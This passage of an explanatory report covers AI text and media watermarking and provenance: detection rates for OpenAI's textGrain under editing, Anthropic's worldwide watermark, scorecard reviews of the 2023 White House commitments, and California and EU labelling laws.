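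Editing hurts detection far more than short length does. In tests on 400-token texts, detection fell from 92% to 66% when OpenAI replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when it replaced 25%, China Science Daily reported. The drop is steep because each replaced word also spoils the numbers for the next few tokens. For instance, if the key used the three preceding tokens, replacing a quarter of the tokens at random would leave less than a third with their watermark intact.

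These figures support OpenAI's 2024 warning that a text watermark is easy to defeat. They also seem inconsistent with its statement that the earlier tool was effective against paraphrasing. OpenAI never published results for that tool, so it isn't possible to tell whether textGrain is more fragile or OpenAI overstated how well the earlier tool worked.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's analysis suggests that textGrain could be more fragile than the earlier tool, if that tool was Aaronson's. They consider texts of *n* tokens in which only a fraction of about n^(−p) still carries the watermark after editing, and in which the model's uncertainty about each token shrinks like n^(−q). For very long texts, textGrain is detectable only if p + q is below 1/2, while Aaronson's scheme is detectable as long as 2p + q is below 1. With q at 0.4, textGrain tolerates values of p up to 0.1 and Aaronson's scheme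 up to 0.3, so Aaronson's survives much heavier editing. They trace the loss to the limited number of columns in textGrain's table rather than to the entropy budget itself, since another scheme they construct removes the same amount of entropy and stays detectable where textGrain doesn't. The result concerns a mathematical limit and doesn't predict detection rates for a school essay. The two work outside OpenAI, at the University of Pennsylvania, though Li was also a researcher there.

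Sander and colleagues at Meta tested the schemes on an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, with a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. When they set the schemes to give equally varied answers, they detected 89% of 200-token answers marked with textGrain, the same as for SynthID's text version and slightly below the 91% for their own TextSeal2. Detection rates fell with speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up a model in which a smaller one drafts several tokens for the large one to check. The rate fell to 67% for textGrain and 50% for SynthID, but only to 89% for TextSeal2. textGrain's own method for this setting raised its detection rate to 84% but produced about 5% fewer tokens per round. Although Meta has a rival product to promote, its figures broadly support OpenAI's claim that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches OpenAI had tested, including SynthID.

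Li acknowledged that even a correct detection doesn't show whether ChatGPT wrote an essay or only polished it. He thinks the watermark is mainly useful against people who paste AI text without changing it. Schools and publishers could reasonably treat a detection as a reason to look more closely, but not as proof of misconduct.

### Anthropic's worldwide watermark

Anthropic announced a text watermark on 14 August 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI. It gave the same legal reason but, unlike OpenAI, applies the watermark worldwide, to all text from supported Claude models. The watermark is a version of SynthID's text method. According to an Anthropic help page, it covers the API and access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so business customers don't have to opt in.

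Anthropic apparently chose worldwide marking for practical reasons. It said it had no durable way to limit the watermark by region and would keep evaluating other approaches. The columnist Graham Barlow, in TechRadar's *ChatGPT will soon start secretly watermarking its answers*, recalled that worldwide marking had seemed "a bit of an overreaction" when Anthropic announced it. But it is much more useful for tracing AI text, because an article generated in New York can be read in Paris a minute later, and OpenAI's default would leave that article unmarked.

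Anthropic's coverage had gaps too. It was still adding the watermark to models released before 2 August, and its detector was in a private preview. Neither company gave the general public a way to check text.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI has finished its rollout. The company promised the watermark within "weeks" of 5 October, but on 6 November Timewell (2026), a Japanese website, still described the launch as under way and could not confirm that the watermark had reached users. OpenAI also planned to open-source textGrain and add detail to its technical report. It has not said whether the watermark will become the default outside the EU.

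## How reviewers judged the pledge, and the move to binding law

### The first-anniversary reviews

Outside reviewers rated OpenAI highly on provenance, but they relied heavily on the company's own account. One of the first reviews, Heikkilä's (2024) *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, appeared in MIT Technology Review a year and a day after the White House event. Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. All but Inflection replied, and outside researchers commented on the answers.

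The magazine rated the signatories as a group "Good" on the fifth commitment, so the rating is little evidence of how OpenAI in particular did. One of the outside researchers, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, doubted that the pledges had changed what the companies did. OpenAI's history somewhat supports his doubt, since the company was already discussing image provenance in early 2023.

The newsletter Transformer was harsher in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, which called adherence "patchy". But the article's examples concern other commitments, such as testing models before release and paying outsiders to report flaws, and it doesn't discuss watermarks or metadata. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, said in the article that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often in a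 weak way, a description that fits the provenance pledge well.

### OpenAI's full score

The most detailed assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies: the original seven, eight that signed in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the White House's wording, then looked for public evidence that each company met each indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team, which included Bommasani, settled the rest by discussion.

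The reviewers counted only what the companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company could control its score by deciding what to publish. A company could therefore lose points for good work it had not disclosed, and evidence from anyone else could not count against it.

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. One of the five points OpenAI missed was for helping citizens understand AI. The researchers considered OpenAI's Societal Resilience Fund for that point but decided that it covered only what AI can do, not AI's limitations or impact.

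OpenAI scored four out of four on provenance. The evidence for all four points comes only from the company's May 2024 post about its provenance work, and some points are more convincing than others.

The first two points are for marking audio and marking visual content. Wang and colleagues justify both with the same sentence, which credits OpenAI with "tamper-resistant watermarking on their generated audiovisual content". This is wrong for images. DALL·E 3 images had signed metadata at the time, but OpenAI didn't add an invisible watermark to its images until May 2026. OpenAI would still have earned the point for visual content, because provenance data can be used instead of a watermark under both the scoring criteria and the pledge.

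The audio point is harder to defend. The criteria call for marks on audio from "publicly available" models, but the watermark described in the May 2024 post was in Voice Engine, which was still in limited preview. Without this point, OpenAI would have scored 24 out of 30, level with Anthropic.

The third point is for a tool that can identify the company's own content, and the evidence is the DALL·E 3 classifier. Access to the classifier was restricted, but the criteria require a company only to develop a tool, not to let the public use it. The fourth point, for working with others on a common standard, has the strongest support because OpenAI had joined C2PA's steering committee.

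A full score on provenance was also common, with 14 of the 16 companies getting one. Eight of those, including Anthropic, received all four points by default because they made no audio or visual models. Of the eight companies that did make such models, only Apple, with no points, and Stability AI, with three, fell short.

Wang and colleagues generally judged each company by its flagship model, and they gave Nvidia full marks on provenance because its flagship produced no audio or images. OpenAI's flagship, o1, produces text, so OpenAI might also have received full marks by default under a stricter reading of the method. Wang and colleagues sensibly looked at DALL·E 3 and Voice Engine instead, but the inconsistency shows how little readers can learn about a company's practice from a full score.

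The main limitation of the scoring is that Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard, even if a company's other conduct contradicted them. OpenAI's points are therefore evidence that it had built certain measures, but not that those measures worked on images and videos in circulation. The Washington Post's finding that eight platforms dropped or hid Sora's credentials would not have changed the score, even if the newspaper had published it before the cutoff.

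The cutoff also came nine months before Sora 2, whose version for developers lacked credentials, and well before OpenAI adopted SynthID and opened its public checking tool. Reviewers assessing the pledge now would have stronger evidence for audio and checking tools, but would find video harder to judge.

Transformer and the scorecard conflict on another commitment, which is a reason to treat individual points with some caution. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that OpenAI's bug bounty, its programme of rewards for reporting flaws, excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for including them.

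They didn't try to settle Bommasani's earlier question of whether the pledge had changed anything, but they recommended that future commitments require public reports. Such reports could help show what companies did differently because of a promise.

### A related promise on elections

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, reviewed a separate but overlapping pledge, an accord against deceptive AI content in elections that OpenAI and other companies signed at a security conference in Munich in February 2024. The first of the accord's eight commitments covers technology for identifying AI content, including watermarks, signed metadata and classifiers. The center asked OpenAI about both the accord and the White House commitments, but its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rates companies only on the accord.

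The center rated three sets of answers from the companies: replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, updates on the accord's website that September, and replies to its own request that winter. For each commitment, it gave each company the best of its three ratings. It accepted the companies' claims without verifying them.

OpenAI's combined rating was "Commitment met" on all eight commitments, but the Brennan Center's notes on the individual answers are less favorable. OpenAI's first two answers on detecting deceptive content in circulation earned only "Partially met", the first because OpenAI had not yet deployed its image classifier. The third answer raised the rating to "met", although the center's notes on it list only a process for disclosing vulnerabilities and the automatic refusal of forbidden prompts, neither of which helps anyone find fakes that are already online.

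OpenAI got the top rating on provenance technology all three times. In its reply to the Brennan Center, sent on 16 January 2025, OpenAI also went through the White House commitments one by one. It listed measures it had already announced under the fifth commitment, such as the Voice Engine watermark and the metadata in DALL·E 3 images. The list is useful as OpenAI's own case that it kept the pledge, but the center's rating adds little independent support.

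The AI researcher Andrew Ng had expected more from this commitment. In 2023 he argued that because it was measurable, it could show whether voluntary regulation works. *The Batch*, a newsletter from his education company DeepLearning.AI, was sceptical about the package as a whole. Its article *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* suggested that the companies might already be following most of it.

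Ng was right that this commitment was easier to check than most. Anyone can check whether OpenAI adds metadata to a file or belongs to C2PA, but it is much harder to judge whether a company is "empowering trust and safety teams", as another commitment puts it. However, the reviewers measured whether OpenAI had introduced provenance tools, not how often people could recognise its content when they came across it. The Post and Indicator came closer to testing recognition, and their results were far worse than the scorecards suggest. If Ng's test was about outcomes, voluntary regulation did poorly on it.

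### The California bill OpenAI supported

Before these later reviews, in August 2024, OpenAI backed AB 3211, a California bill on labelling AI content that proposed to make provenance a legal duty (Tong, 2024, *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content*, Reuters). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Assembly member Buffy Wicks, that new technology and standards could help people avoid confusing human-made content with "photorealistic AI-generated content".

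OpenAI criticized another California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to test some models for safety. It probably found AB 3211 easier to accept because it already attached metadata to its images and the bill would have put similar duties on its competitors. AB 3211 would also have applied to the platforms, which the White House pledge left out.

Lawmakers amended AB 3211 six times, so its requirements varied by version. An early version would have made AI companies put invisible and "maximally indelible" watermarks in the content their systems created, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It also set requirements for camera makers and large online platforms. A summary on the legislation tracker BillTrack50 describes labels for content of unknown provenance, yearly reports from platforms, and penalties of up to $100,000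 for each intentional or grossly negligent violation.

It is unclear whether the bill's final version would have forced OpenAI to watermark text. Analyses by the Assembly committee and, later, the California Senate Judiciary Committee both define a generative AI system as one that can produce text as well as images, video and audio. Combined with the early duty to watermark a system's content, that definition would seem to include ChatGPT's answers. But the bill's opening findings, in the policy archive AGORA's copy, *California AB 3211 (Digital Content Provenance Standards)*, mention only images, audio and video, and Kwon's letter stressed photorealistic content. OpenAI backed the bill about three weeks after explaining why it was still holding back its text watermark, so it probably didn't expect the bill to force a release.

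The Assembly had passed AB 3211 62–0, but the full Senate never voted on it. On 31 August 2024, the last day of the session, the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file at Senator Gonzalez's request, and CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024) lists it as failed.

### The California law that passed

A separate bill, SB 942, did become law in September 2024 as the California AI Transparency Act. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure naming the company and the system in the images, video and audio their systems make, and offer users the option of a visible one. They must also give the public a free tool for checking whether content came from their system.

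This goes well beyond the pledge, which allowed OpenAI to keep its checking tools private. The act also imposes a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day separately. A violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

SB 942 does not require companies to mark text. A draft on the legislation site LegiPlex included text in its definition of generative AI, as AB 3211 did, but the duties in the final act cover only images, video and audio.

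In 2025 Wicks introduced another bill, AB 853, which extended the act to large online platforms, makers of cameras and other recording devices, and sites that host AI models (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025). The new law also postponed the original duties from January to 2 August 2026, when the EU's marking rules were due to start.

The most important addition is a rule for platforms. According to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, from 1 January 2027 they may not knowingly strip provenance data from uploads, as far as this is technically feasible and if the data follows a widely adopted standard. C2PA metadata should qualify. The rule targets the stripping that made OpenAI's metadata nearly useless on social media, a problem OpenAI could not have fixed with a promise of its own.

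OpenAI opened its public checking tool for images in May 2026 and extended it to audio on 31 July, two days before California's requirement to provide public access was due to begin. This timing is better evidence of the law's influence than of the pledge's, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI acted because of the law.

### Article 50 and the code of practice

The EU's rules cover more than California's because they include text. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. Providers may take into account the cost, the state of the art and the limits of each type of content.

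"Robust" is therefore still open to argument, as it was in the pledge. But under Article 50 OpenAI has to defend its interpretation to a regulator that can fine it. The qualification about types of content matters most for text, since OpenAI can argue that a watermark that weakens after moderate editing is the best current methods allow. The article also exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's input. Some of the light proofreading that worried OpenAI in 2024 may fall under that exemption.

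A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, a far stronger incentive to comply than the California penalties.

The marking duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market got more time, but published accounts disagree on whether their deadline is 2 December 2026 or 2 February 2027. The December date is probably correct, because it comes from the compromise EU lawmakers reached after the European Commission proposed the February date in its original proposal to amend the act.

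The difference affects whether OpenAI's text watermark, which it announced on 5 October, was on time. If ChatGPT counts as an existing system, OpenAI started within the extra time, but a slow rollout could still have missed a December deadline. If adding a new model makes ChatGPT a new system, OpenAI was about two months late for any model released after 2 August.

The EU code of practice that OpenAI backed in June 2026 is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they are meeting their legal duty under Article 50. Drafts of the code called for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, on the grounds that neither is enough alone. OpenAI had adopted both for images a few weeks before it backed the code, so by then it took a stricter view of what marking requires, or at least of what regulators would accept.

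### Whether the new laws end the pledge

The 2023 commitments were to lapse once regulations on much the same issues came into force. The provenance commitment now has two plausible replacements. Article 50 covers all the media in the pledge, plus text. California's act covers the same media as the pledge and gives the public a right to check content, which is closer to the pledge's stated aim than its own terms were.

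There are good reasons to think the pledge still stands, though. The expiry clause refers to the commitments as a set, and rules on marking content do not replace promises about safety testing or cybersecurity. OpenAI also made the pledge to the US government, and no federal law imposes the same marking duties across the country. A European or state law does not neatly replace a promise to the White House, even if companies often apply one standard everywhere. The change of administration did not cancel the pledge either. Wang and colleagues note that the government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the voluntary commitments.

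The question has little practical effect for images and audio, because OpenAI doesn't limit those marks to Europe or California. It would matter more if OpenAI released another video generator. EU law would require OpenAI to mark the videos, but in most of the United States the 2023 pledge would still be the main promise that it would do so.
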